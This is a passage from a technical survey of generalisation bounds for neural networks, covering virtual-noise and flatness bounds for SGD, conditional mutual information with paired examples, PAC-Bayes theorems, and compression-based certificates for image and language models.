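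Peng, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, measured the discrepancy for Wang and Mao's version. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of batch size and learning rate. For each combination, they trained six networks from the same initial weights, each on a different sixth of the training data. As the batch size fell, the measured generalisation gap fell but the bound rose. The trajectory term caused this error, while the flatness term mostly moved in the right direction.

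Part of the problem is that the trajectory term charges for the whole path. An alternative that Neu and colleagues had also proposed uses only the end. If the initial weights are fixed, the copy's final weights are normal around W with variance τ²T per weight. Comparing them with a normal distribution around the average E[W] gives

I(W̃;S) ≤ E‖W − E[W]‖² / (2τ²T).

If the fluctuations at different steps are unrelated, their squared lengths add up, and the new trajectory term is smaller by a factor of √T, or 100 for 10,000 steps. This is because the noise from all the steps now hides the final weights, whereas in the step-by-step version each gradient is hidden only by the noise from its own step. If later steps undo earlier ones, the term shrinks further. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, with the noise level factored out, the trajectory term fell from about 1 to about 0.01. It also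 became nearly independent of batch size, which is an improvement on the wrong trend but still incorrect.

### Shifting the weights before adding noise

To correct the trend, Peng and colleagues move each network towards the average of all runs before adding the virtual noise. The shift G may depend on everything in the run, including the data and the whole path, so they call the result an omniscient trajectory. Bringing the runs closer together reduces the information term, which now contains ‖W − E[W] + G‖² instead of ‖W − E[W]‖². In return, the bound includes a penalty for the change in loss that the shift causes:

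E[L_S(W + G) − L_S(W)] − E[L(W + G) − L(W)].

With their choice of G, the shift is mostly along flat directions, where it hardly changes the loss. Apart from a small correction for the gradient, it removes a fraction c/(c + k) of a network's deviation from the average in a direction with curvature k. The constant c is proportional to λ, which the analyst chooses. With c = 10, the shift removes 99% of the deviation where the curvature is 0.1 and only 10% where it is 90.

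The theorem assumes that the loss is sub-Gaussian for every setting of the weights, that it is three times continuously differentiable, and that the error of its Taylor expansion is uniformly bounded. ResNet-18 does not strictly meet these assumptions, because its activation function has a kink. Peng and colleagues capped the cross-entropy loss at 12 ln 10, about 27.6, to make it sub-Gaussian.

With λ = 10⁹, the bound followed the measured gap as batch size and learning rate varied, and exceeded it by only a few per cent. The trajectory term fell to about 10⁻⁸. It changed with batch size in the same direction as the gap, but still rose with the learning rate while the gap fell.

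This accuracy is less impressive than it looks. At λ = 10⁹ the constant c is roughly a billion, far above any plausible curvature, so the shift takes every network almost exactly to the average w̄. A fixed point such as w̄ has the same expected loss on the training sample as on new data, so the two terms containing it cancel in the penalty, leaving

E[L(W) − L_S(W)],

which is the gap itself. Peng and colleagues evaluate the penalty on test data, so at this setting their bound is essentially a direct measurement of the quantity it is supposed to limit. They report that the information-theoretic parts nearly vanish and that the penalty makes up most of the bound, and they regard its reliance on gradients of the expected loss as the main limitation. The smaller values λ = 1 and λ = 1,000 leave more work to the information term, but the resulting bounds are looser. The device also has a purely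 theoretical use, since it restores a vanishing bound for gradient descent on convex problems where Gaussian perturbation alone provably fails.

Their measurements also cast doubt on the older flatness term. The best virtual noise for Wang and Mao's bound had a variance of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per step, which over 10,000 steps adds up to a standard deviation of 0.4 on every weight. A second-order expansion may be badly wrong over such a distance. Wang and Mao had dropped the curvature of the expected loss. Peng and colleagues included it and found that it was orders of magnitude larger than the curvature of the training loss, which made the flatness term negative and the optimised bound minus infinity. The shifted version needs a total standard deviation of only about 0.0014, where the expansion is much more reliable.

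### Noise that depends on the training history

All these bounds require the noise schedule to be fixed before training, which wastes noise on steps that do not need it. Suppose that all the gradient dispersion occurs in a tenth of the steps and is spread equally among them. Concentrating the virtual noise on those steps would cut Wang and Mao's optimised bound by 54%, but the analyst would have to know in advance which steps they are.

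In May 2026 Partohaghighi relaxed this requirement by letting the covariance of the virtual noise at step t depend on the weights, minibatches and gradients before that step, but not on the current minibatch or anything later. For example, an analyst could scale the noise in each direction by a running average of past squared gradients, as the Adam optimiser does with its step sizes. Given the past, the noise is still normal with a known covariance, so the calculation for a single step still holds.

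The difficulty lies in the distribution to which the proof compares each step. That distribution must not have access to the training sample, because the divergence from it would otherwise fail to count information about the sample. It may use the following:

- the noisy path up to that point;
- settings fixed in advance;
- randomness independent of the data.

A covariance computed from real gradients generally depends on the data in ways that the permitted information does not determine, so the comparison distribution cannot always have the same covariance. Partohaghighi recovers the simple form of the bound only when the permitted information determines the covariance. Otherwise the bound contains an extra term for the mismatch between the two covariances.

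This charge can be large. If the actual noise variance is ρ times the variance in the comparison distribution, for every weight, the extra divergence is

(d/2)(ρ − 1 − ln ρ) nats per step.

With a million weights, a 10% variance mismatch adds about 2,345 nats per step to the bound's information term. With 50,000 examples and a loss in [0, 1], 43 such steps make the bound vacuous. A 1% mismatch adds 25 nats per step and makes the bound vacuous after about 4,000 steps. The increase is large because an observer can estimate the variance from a million noisy coordinates to within about 0.14%, and can therefore recover any information it contains about the data.

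Partohaghighi also clarifies that the gradient term, the squared distance between a minibatch gradient and the gradient of the expected loss, equals on average a variance plus a squared bias. The bias is zero in a single pass over fresh examples, but on later passes the weights have already adapted to the examples in the batch, so the bias can be substantial and the term is no longer a variance.

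### Explanation and certification

Noise that SGD never adds can still be used to measure how much a trained network's performance depends on the exact values of its weights. If the network performs as well after a random change to its weights, its performance does not depend on their exact values, whether or not anyone makes the change. The bound is a valid theorem about the unmodified algorithm, provided that it includes the exact flatness term.

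The current versions have little practical value as certificates, though. They bound an average over samples, and they contain gradients or curvatures of the expected loss, which can only be estimated from held-out data. With 10,000 held-out images, anyone can use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the error rate of one particular network directly, to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

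The argument that the bounds explain generalisation is stronger but incomplete. Neu and colleagues state that their result does not explain why SGD should follow paths with small gradient variation or end in flat regions, and they doubt that anyone could prove a matching lower bound. Their bound also shows no benefit from averaging the weights over many steps, although this is known to stabilise training. They attribute this limitation to the first step of the proof, which replaces the information in the final weights with the information in the whole path.

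Flatness can also differ between networks that make identical predictions. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but raises the curvature in the outgoing weights a hundredfold. A bound that uses equal noise on all weights therefore changes while the generalisation gap does not. Neu and colleagues allow a different amount of noise in each direction, which can compensate for this rescaling if the analyst chooses the noise accordingly.

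Interventions provide some evidence that the two terms matter. Wang and Mao changed the training objective to favour weights whose loss stays low under random perturbation. For VGG16, another image network, this raised test accuracy from 72.2% to 75.1% on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and from 93.7% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10. They also tried to reduce gradient dispersion directly, by shrinking any gradient that was longer than the gradient a fixed number of steps earlier. When 20% of the MNIST labels were random, the network kept a test accuracy of about 80%, close to the best possible with such labels, instead of memorising the random labels. The same intervention brought no significant improvement on clean data.

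## Measuring whether the output reveals which examples were used

Virtual noise gives finite bounds for plain SGD, but these bounds include a flatness term that depends on the unknown distribution. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) changes the measure of dependence instead. I(W;S) reflects how much of the sample someone could reconstruct from the model, and with continuous data it is infinite if the model reveals even one example. The new measure reflects how well someone could pick out the training examples from a list that also contains an equal number of unused ones.

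### Pairs and selector bits

The construction starts with n pairs of examples, all drawn independently from D. Z̃ denotes the whole collection, and Z̃ᵢ,₀ and Z̃ᵢ,₁ denote the two members of pair i. The selector J = (J₁, …, Jₙ) consists of n fair coin flips, independent of the pairs and of the seed. Each flip Jᵢ determines which member of pair i goes into the training sample S, and the other is left unused. S is still n independent draws from D, so the learning problem is unchanged, and the unused examples exist only in the analysis. The measure of dependence is I(W;J|Z̃), the information that the model W provides about the selector when all the pairs are known. Haghifam and colleagues used the same framework for Langevin dynamics.

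Knowing the candidates reduces each example to one bit. An algorithm that publishes k of its training examples and reveals nothing about the others has an information of k ln 2 nats. No algorithm can exceed n ln 2, the entropy of J. The new quantity is also never larger than the old one. The model depends on the pairs and the selector only through S, so the chain rule gives

I(W;S) = I(W;Z̃) + I(W;J|Z̃).

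The difference can be extreme. Suppose the task is to find a threshold on a line that separates points labelled 0 from points labelled 1, and the algorithm returns the largest training point labelled 0. If the points come from a continuous distribution, I(W;S) is infinite. But someone who already knows the pairs learns only which of the 2n points was returned. This is at most ln(2n) nats of information, or about 11.5 for n = 50,000.

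### Deriving the bound

Fix the pairs. For a model w and selector values j, the average loss on the unused examples minus the average loss on the used ones is

g(w, j) = (1/n) Σᵢ (−1)^jᵢ Δᵢ(w), with Δᵢ(w) = ℓ(w, Z̃ᵢ,₁) − ℓ(w, Z̃ᵢ,₀).

Now replace J with fresh coin flips J′ that had nothing to do with training. Each term becomes Δᵢ or −Δᵢ with equal probability, so it averages zero. For a loss in [0, 1] it lies between −1 and 1 and is therefore 1-sub-Gaussian, and the average of n independent terms is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/√n. The Donsker–Varadhan argument from the theorem of Xu and Raginsky then applies unchanged, with J in place of S, and limits the average of g(W, J) for these pairs to the square root of 2/n times the disintegrated information. The unused examples are independent of W, so averaging g over the pairs as well gives exactly the expected gap. Moving that average inside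 the root gives

|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ sqrt(2 I(W;J|Z̃)/n).

For the threshold algorithm above, the paired bound is 0.021. For 1,000 nats and n = 50,000, it is 0.2, twice what the I(W;S) bound gives for the same number of nats. The paired bound is therefore better only when conditioning on the pairs reduces the information to less than a quarter of I(W;S).

When the quantity is at its maximum of n ln 2 nats, the bound is the square root of 2 ln 2, about 1.18, for any sample size. The bound can therefore be vacuous even though the quantity is finite. It falls below 1 only if the model reveals less than half a nat (0.72 bits) per pair.

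Like the earlier theorem, this one concerns an average over samples and seeds. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the mean squared gap by (3I(W;J|Z̃) + 2)/n, but at 1,000 nats this guarantees with 95% confidence only that the gap is at most 1.1. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) proves a version that depends on the confidence level only through a logarithm. This version still averages over the seed, but it replaces the average information with a KL divergence for the pairs and selector that actually occurred.

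### Knowing the pairs and knowing the seed

I(W;J|Z̃) is conditioned on the pairs, which identify the examples that could have been in the training sample. It is averaged over the seed, which determines how the algorithm turned the sample into a model.

Take the one-time pad again, with n = 1. The output gives no information about J, even to someone who has both members of the pair. Adding the seed reveals the training bit, which identifies J whenever the two members differ. That happens half the time, so I(W;J|Z̃,R) is half of ln 2, about 0.35 nats. In general,

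I(W;J|Z̃,R) = I(W;J|Z̃) + I(R;J|W,Z̃),

and, as with I(W;S), revealing the seed never lowers the information. The ceiling of n ln 2 still holds, though, so even the full seed cannot make the quantity infinite. Hellström and Durisi give a bound that conditions on both and averages over pairs and seeds outside the square root. With the averages inside the root, conditioning on the seed only loosens the bound. With them outside, which version is smaller is unclear.

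Neither kind of conditioning solves the problem for a deterministic algorithm. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that each choice of training examples will most likely produce different weights. The weights then determine J, so the bound is 1.18 however well the network generalises.

### From weights to predictions to losses

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's predictions, and the proof uses the model only through its losses on the pairs. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore replace W with Fᵢ, the network's two predictions on pair i, and obtain

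|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E[ sqrt(2 I^Z̃(Fᵢ;Jᵢ)) ],

where I^Z̃ is the disintegrated information for one fixed set of pairs. Once the pairs are known, anyone with the weights can compute the predictions, and computing something from W cannot add information about J that W did not already contain. This is the data-processing inequality. They also prove that using larger groups of pairs never tightens the bound, so the version that is easiest to compute is also the best in this family.

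Suppose an algorithm that learns a threshold encodes its whole training set in the threshold's far decimal places, where it affects almost no predictions. The information in the weights is then maximal, and the weight-based bound is vacuous. But for a class of VC dimension d, the predictions on all the pairs together still carry at most d ln(2en/d) nats of information. Thresholds have d = 1, so with n = 50,000 this limit is 12.5 nats and the prediction-based bound is 0.022. The limit holds for every algorithm that returns a threshold, and the resulting bound matches the classical rate up to a logarithmic factor.

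Both predictions in a pair are necessary. An algorithm that memorises its training examples and gives the same answer everywhere else overfits, yet its predictions on the unused examples alone reveal nothing about J. Using only the predictions on training examples can make the bound far too loose, because comparing them with the known labels can reveal J.

The predictions on one pair can carry little information about which member was used for training, even if training is deterministic, because the other n − 1 coin flips still change the rest of the training sample. If a network labels both members of a pair correctly whichever one it trained on, that pair contributes zero. No pair can contribute more than ln 2 nats.

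Hellström and Durisi go from predictions to losses. With two classes nothing changes, since the known label and the loss together determine the prediction. With ten classes, a pair of predictions has 100 possible values, but a pair of 0–1 losses has only four, because all wrong answers count alike. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, keep only the difference Δᵢ between the two losses, which has three possible values. Each step discards detail, so

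I(Δᵢ;Jᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(lossesᵢ;Jᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(Fᵢ;Jᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(W;Jᵢ|Z̃).

They then drop the conditioning on the pairs. Because Jᵢ is independent of Z̃, this can only lower the information further, for the same reason that hiding the seed does. The whole progression makes the bound less general, because a bound on the information in the losses covers only the loss function used to compute it, while a bound on the information in the weights covers every loss function in [0, 1].

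### An exact formula for networks with no training errors

Suppose a network has zero training error and the loss is 0–1. The two losses in a pair then differ only if the network gets the unused example wrong, and the sign of the difference shows which example that was. A nonzero difference thus reveals the full bit, and a zero difference reveals nothing. The information per pair is the expected error times ln 2, and Wang and Mao obtain an equality:

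E[L(W)] = (1/(n ln 2)) Σᵢ I(Δᵢ;Jᵢ).

A network that mislabels 14% of new examples reveals 0.097 nats per pair. Different theorems turn that same information into very different bounds:

| Form of the bound | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Square root of twice the information | 0.44 |
| Four times the information | 0.39 |
| 2 − 2 exp(−information) | 0.18 |
| Information divided by ln 2 | 0.14 |

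*Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (Wang and Mao, 2024) gives the bound in the second row and shows why the square-root bound is looser than necessary. The proof of the square-root bound allows every loss difference to be as large as 1. Wang and Mao's more detailed bound instead contains the average of Δᵢ², which is small when the two losses in a pair rarely differ. The third row is Hellström and Durisi's bound, which uses the KL divergence between two coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the training loss, and the second's is the average of the training and expected losses. Unlike the bound in the last row, this one remains valid when there are a few training errors.

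The exact formula is less of an achievement than it looks, because it restates the test error in units of information. Its only input is how often the network errs on examples not used in training.

### Estimating the information by repeated training

Experimenters can estimate the low-dimensional versions by counting. Harutyunyan and colleagues draw 2n labelled examples and arrange them in pairs. They flip the n coins, train a network on the selected half, and record its predictions on all the pairs. They repeat these three steps many times with the same pairs, then count for each pair how often each combination of predictions occurred with each value of Jᵢ. Their estimate is the mutual information computed from these frequencies.

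| | Digits 4 and 9 from MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4-layer convolutional, about 200,000 weights | ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet |
| Training examples n | 75, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 | 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 |
| Draws of pairs | 5 | 1 |
| Selector draws per set of pairs | 30 | 40 |

For the MNIST runs, they fixed the seed that controls the initial weights and the shuffling of the data, so only the pairs and the selector varied. The estimate therefore applies to the deterministic algorithm defined by that one seed. When they repeated the experiment with a fresh seed for each run, neither the gap nor the bound changed much. Hellström and Durisi, who reused both set-ups, also fixed the seed except when they tested SGLD.

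Thirty runs are few for estimating mutual information. The estimate cannot be negative, so chance patterns bias it upwards. Suppose the network's answer on a pair varies between two about equally likely outcomes, for reasons unrelated to Jᵢ. The true information is zero, but with 30 runs the pair's term in the bound still averages about 0.15. Pairs with stable predictions avoid this problem, and well-trained networks have many of them. The published values are therefore upwardly biased estimates of a bound, not guaranteed bounds.

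### Bounds and gaps on image networks

On CIFAR-10, the estimated bound was about three times the true gap at every sample size. With 20,000 training examples, the gap was 5 percentage points and the bound was 16. On the two MNIST digits, the bound stayed below 100% with as few as 75 training examples. Making every layer four times wider, which raised the number of weights to about 3 million, did not change the results much.

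Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained with SGLD to compare their prediction-based bound with the SGLD bound of Negrea and colleagues. After one pass through 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the generalisation gap was around 0.02, the prediction-based bound about 0.1 and the SGLD bound about 0.45. On MNIST, the SGLD bound was better for the first 12 passes. After that it kept accumulating terms and rose to very high values, while the prediction-based bound followed the gap.

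The prediction-based bound was too large early in training, when the gap was extremely small. Hellström and Durisi suggest two explanations. The SGLD bound averages over the seed outside the square root, which may help at that stage, and the estimated information may be too high where the true information is low. Their own bound reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

In all three of their experiments, their KL-based bound was well below the square-root version. On MNIST with up to 1,000 examples, where every network reached zero training error, the formula that divides the information by ln 2 was tighter still. At 4,000 examples, some networks made training errors, so the formula no longer applied. Wang and Mao's 2023 paper improves on the KL-based bound for both image tasks by adding a term for how much the loss varies across training examples. On artificial ten-class data that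 no linear classifier could separate, only their square-root bound without conditioning on the pairs stayed below 100% at every sample size.

### One family of bounds

Pairing is only one way to mix used and unused examples. In May 2026, Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, allowed any number m of unused examples. They divide all n + m candidates into k equal blocks and choose n/k training examples at random from each. Known bounds correspond to particular choices:

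| Unused examples m | Blocks k | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| n | n | One pair for each training example |
| 1 | 1 | Leave-one-out |
| Without limit | 1 | Xu and Raginsky, whole sample |
| Without limit | n | Bu and colleagues, one example at a time |

The results in the last two rows, proved for a finite set of models, connect recognition with reconstruction. As the list of candidates grows without limit, the list stops helping, and the information the output gives about which examples were used approaches the information it gives about the examples themselves.

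The choice of m matters. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 different training samples, whereas pairs allow 2ⁿ, but the leave-one-out bound can be loose even on very simple problems. If the examples are coin flips with a 40% chance of heads and the algorithm returns their average, someone who knows all n + 1 flips can subtract to find out whether the missing one was heads. This reveals about 0.67 nats of information however large n is, and the leave-one-out bound approaches 0.58 while the true gap in squared error shrinks as 1/n. The bounds with one block per training example shrink as 1/√n in the same problem. Lu and colleagues also show that revealing only one candidate at a time, instead of a whole block, lowers the information, and that the leave-one-out bound then shrinks.

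Their other main result extends the exact formula to networks that make training errors. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, had already derived such bounds, and Dong and colleagues cover any bounded loss. Let a be the expected training error, b the expected error on new data, θ = n/(n + m) the share of candidates used for training, and h(p) the entropy of a coin with probability p of heads. For the 0–1 loss, Lu and colleagues prove that

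h(θa + (1 − θ)b) − θh(a) − (1 − θ)h(b)

equals the information that the loss on one candidate gives about whether the algorithm trained on it. With as many unused examples as used ones, a training error of 5% and an error of 10% on new data correspond to 0.0046 nats. The formula recovers the gap of 0.05 exactly, whereas an earlier square-root bound by Wang and Mao for single losses turns the same 0.0046 nats into 0.19.

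The equality assumes that reordering the training examples does not change the output's distribution. SGD satisfies this if it shuffles the data at random and the analysis averages over the minibatch order V. With V fixed, an example's position in the list determines when SGD uses it, so the assumption generally fails in experiments with a fixed seed. Lu and colleagues report numerical tests on mean estimation, not on neural networks.

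### The cost of an estimate

For their largest CIFAR-10 experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues needed 40,000 labelled images and 40 training runs, each leaving half the images unused. A single run would provide 20,000 test images, enough to estimate that network's error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. The information estimate requires 40 times the computation and gives a bound of 16 percentage points on an average generalisation gap of 5. Liu and colleagues, who derive paired versions of their own inequalities, note that practitioners already compute the loss on unused examples minus the loss on used ones when they test a model.

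The bounds can do more than a test set only if someone can limit the information by analysing the algorithm. Harutyunyan and colleagues do this for deterministic algorithms whose predictions are stable. Let β be the root-mean-square change in the prediction on a training example when another draw replaces that example, and suppose the loss changes by at most γ times any change in the prediction. Adding Gaussian noise to the predictions, only in the proof, bounds the expected gap by

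2√2 · d^(1/4) · sqrt(γβ),

where d is the number of values in each prediction. With d = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.001, the bound is 0.09. Anyone who wants to use it must still establish β for the network in question. The SGLD bounds obtain their limits from gradients along the training path, and Wang and Mao left open whether the same gradients could also limit the information in predictions or losses.

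## PAC-Bayes bounds on a distribution of outputs

Most mutual-information bounds apply to an average over all possible samples. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds still average over models, but they hold with high probability for the one sample in hand. We can calculate or estimate every term on the right-hand side from that sample, so these bounds are the usual way to compute a numerical guarantee for a particular trained network.

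### Prior, posterior and randomised predictor

The analyst fixes a prior distribution P over models before seeing the sample S, then chooses a posterior distribution Q, which may depend on S in any way. This is the usual PAC-Bayes notation, but in the Langevin arguments above, Q was the fixed distribution. Neither P nor Q has to come from Bayes' rule. P may even depend on the unknown data distribution D, as long as it does not depend on S.

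The guarantee concerns a randomised predictor, which draws a fresh model from Q for every input. Its expected loss and training loss are

L(Q) = E_{w∼Q}[L(w)] and L_S(Q) = E_{w∼Q}[L_S(w)].

The posterior Q can be the algorithm's own output distribution, which is the distribution of A(S, R) when the sample S is fixed and the seed R varies. The theorem also holds for every other choice of Q, but a guarantee for a single model drawn from Q requires a single-draw bound.

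### The theorem and its proof

David McAllester published some of the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. The version most in use today comes from Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which dates from 2004. Suppose the loss lies in [0, 1] and n is at least 8. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(L_S(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

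where kl(q‖p) is the KL divergence between two coins with heads probabilities q and p. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)², which gives the simpler form

L(Q) − L_S(Q) ≤ sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The proof starts with one fixed model w and the 0–1 loss. If the model's error rate is p, it makes k errors on n examples with probability C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k examples out of n. Multiplying this by exp(n·kl(k/n‖p)) cancels every factor that contains p, and summing over k leaves

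E_S[exp(n·kl(L_S(w)‖L(w)))] = Σₖ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) ≤ 2√n.

Maurer obtains the last step from Stirling's formula for factorials, and a convexity argument extends the limit to other losses in [0, 1].

Because P does not depend on S, the limit of 2√n survives averaging over models drawn from P. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

E_{w∼P}[exp(n·kl(L_S(w)‖L(w)))] ≤ 2√n/δ.

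No posterior has appeared yet. For any sample that satisfies this inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives, for every Q,

n·E_{w∼Q}[kl(L_S(w)‖L(w))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

Since kl is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the average over Q to move inside it, which completes the proof.

An older version of the bound had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and n − 1 in place of n. Maurer calculates that, at n = 10,000, the change lowers the failure probability for the same bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. For the 0–1 loss, the expectation in the first step is also at least √n, so removing the remaining logarithm would require a different kind of proof.

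### The bound for 1,000 nats

For n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and KL(Q‖P) = 1,000 nats, the logarithmic term adds only 9.1 to the divergence, and the gap is at most the square root of 1,009.1/100,000, or 0.1005. Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average gap is 0.1000 for the same number of nats, so 95% confidence over samples increases the bound by only 0.0005. Their bound for most individual runs was much weaker, at 0.89. PAC-Bayes avoids most of that increase because it uses the divergence for the actual sample and still averages over models.

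Solving the kl inequality numerically gives a tighter bound than the square-root form when the training error is small. At a training error of 2%, it bounds the expected error by 6.2%, compared with 12.1% from the square-root form. At zero training error, the kl bound is 2.0%.

Keeping the divergence to 1,000 nats requires a large network to tolerate a lot of noise in its weights. Suppose the prior is normal around the initial weights with standard deviation τ on each weight, and the posterior has the same spread around the trained weights, a distance r away. The divergence is r²/(2τ²), which equals 1,000 when r = 1 and τ = 0.0224. This formula does not depend on the number of weights, but the length of the noise does, and for a million weights it is about 22. The network must therefore stay accurate when its weights are randomly displaced by about 22 times the distance that training moved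 them.

### Uniform over posteriors, not over models

Uniform convergence bounds the gap by the same amount for every model in a class. The PAC-Bayes theorem also holds for all posteriors at once, but its bound on the gap depends on the posterior Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model w, and the prior P gives w a positive probability P(w), then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(w)). A uniform prior over a finite class H makes this ln|H| for every model, which gives the classical bound again. For a million 32-bit weights, ln|H| is 22.2 million nats. An unequal prior makes the divergence smaller for some models and larger for others. A continuous prior gives every individual model probability zero, so the posterior has to be spread out for the divergence to be finite.

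The theorem holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so an analyst can use the data to find the posterior with the smallest bound without adding a penalty for the search. However, using the data to choose the best of K priors requires dividing δ by K, which adds ln K nats to the bound's complexity term.

### The best prior and mutual information

Now let the posterior be the algorithm's own output distribution, P_{W|S}, and let P_W be its average over samples. The log ratio of P_{W|S} to the prior P is the log ratio of P_{W|S} to P_W plus the log ratio of P_W to P. Taking expectations gives

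E_S[KL(P_{W|S}‖P)] = I(W;S) + KL(P_W‖P).

The last term is zero only if P = P_W, so the expected divergence is smallest when the prior is the algorithm's average output distribution. It then equals the mutual information. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) calls P_W the oracle prior and derives both PAC-Bayes bounds and Xu and Raginsky's theorem from a single inequality by Tong Zhang.

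Nobody can use the oracle prior in practice, because it depends on D. In the noisy sample mean with 1,000 dimensions, 50,000 examples and a noise level of 0.00447, I(W;S) was 347 nats, and the oracle prior is centred on the true mean of the data. If the true mean is 0.1 in every coordinate and the analyst centres the prior on zero instead, even the best choice of variance gives an expected divergence of 3,109 nats. Almost nine-tenths of that divergence arises because the prior is not centred on the average output.

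Training a first network on part of the sample, centring the prior on it, and computing the training loss in the bound from only the remaining examples can bring the prior closer to the oracle. Hellström and colleagues report that this makes bounds for neural networks much tighter. They also cite an objection from Sanae Lotfi and others, who found that keeping the first network and using the remaining examples as an ordinary test set works as well or better.

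### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units by testing how much noise each weight could tolerate. That method fails in a large network, where changing any single weight usually has no visible effect. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, adjusted all the noise levels together by gradient descent. To their knowledge, the resulting bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

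They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images with SGD for 20 passes. They then gave each weight an independent normal distribution, with its mean initially at the trained value, and took 200,000 further gradient steps to minimise a smooth version of the bound. These steps adjusted the means and variances of the weights and the variance of the prior. The bounds hold with probability 0.965.

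| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD | Test error, noisy network | KL in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The bounds are five to six times the noisy networks' test errors, but they depend only mildly on network size, since five times as many weights raised the divergence by two-thirds. On random labels, the noisy network misclassified only 11.2% of the training images. The theorem implies that a posterior with such a low training error on random labels will almost always have a divergence of at least 18,800 nats, so better optimisation could not have produced a small bound there. Dziugaite and Roy found a divergence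 more than ten times that minimum.

The centre of the prior had a large effect on the bound. Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random initial weights, which are part of the seed and independent of the data. Centring it on zero would add a term to the KL divergence for the initial weights. In the network with 471,000 weights, that term would exceed 100,000 nats at the prior variance from which the optimisation started.

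### Added noise and the seed's own distribution

Dziugaite and Roy's posterior describes the weights from one SGD run with Gaussian noise added and the centre moved somewhat by further optimisation, not the distribution of SGD's outputs over different seeds. A bound for that distribution, P_{W|S}, would need its divergence from the prior, and therefore its density, which nobody can calculate for a real network. If the initial weights are fixed and only the minibatch order varies, P_{W|S} consists of finitely many points, so its divergence from any continuous prior is infinite.

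Either distribution can also be much broader than the other. An algorithm that ignores its data and returns its random initial weights has a very broad output distribution, although a little added noise might ruin the output of each run. A deterministic algorithm has no spread over seeds, yet it may end in a region where added noise does no harm. Hellström and colleagues expect networks to keep most of their ability to generalise when training is deterministic, and they cite supporting experiments by Jonas Geiping and others. On that view, the added noise measures how flat the loss is around the trained weights, which has little to do with the randomness of the seed.

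KL divergence also avoids the rescaling problem that affects curvature, because rescaling both distributions along with the weights leaves KL(Q‖P) unchanged.

The bound applies only to the noisy network, whose test error in these experiments was about twice that of the SGD network. Much of the later work has the same restriction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, lists several bounds for convolutional networks that hold only for random ones. As an alternative, London puts the prior and posterior on the seed instead of the weights.

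### Certificates for fixed, compressed models

Compression gives a bound for one fixed model. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a code that turns models into strings of bits, in which no string is the beginning of another. A prior can then give a model with a b-bit code a probability of at least 2^(−b), so a posterior concentrated on that model has a divergence from the prior of at most b ln 2. The 1,000 nats in the worked example correspond to a file of 1,443 bits, or 180 bytes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* reports that a compression method from 2022 gave a bound of 40.9% on the ImageNet error of MobileViT, a small image network.

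For language models, the main difficulty is that the words in a document are not independent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) treats each token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it, as a data point. The bound therefore applies to newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the training text, not to new documents. It covers a fixed model with weights rounded to a few bits, and the model's predictions include a small share of uniform guessing to keep the loss bounded.

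The penalty depends mainly on C, the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. C is about 0.1 for a model stored at 3 bits per weight and trained on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues estimate a total penalty of about 1.8 nats per token, which added to a training loss of about 2 gives a bound of about 3.8. This is nearly twice the training loss but far from vacuous, since uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, and found that it improved as model size increased.

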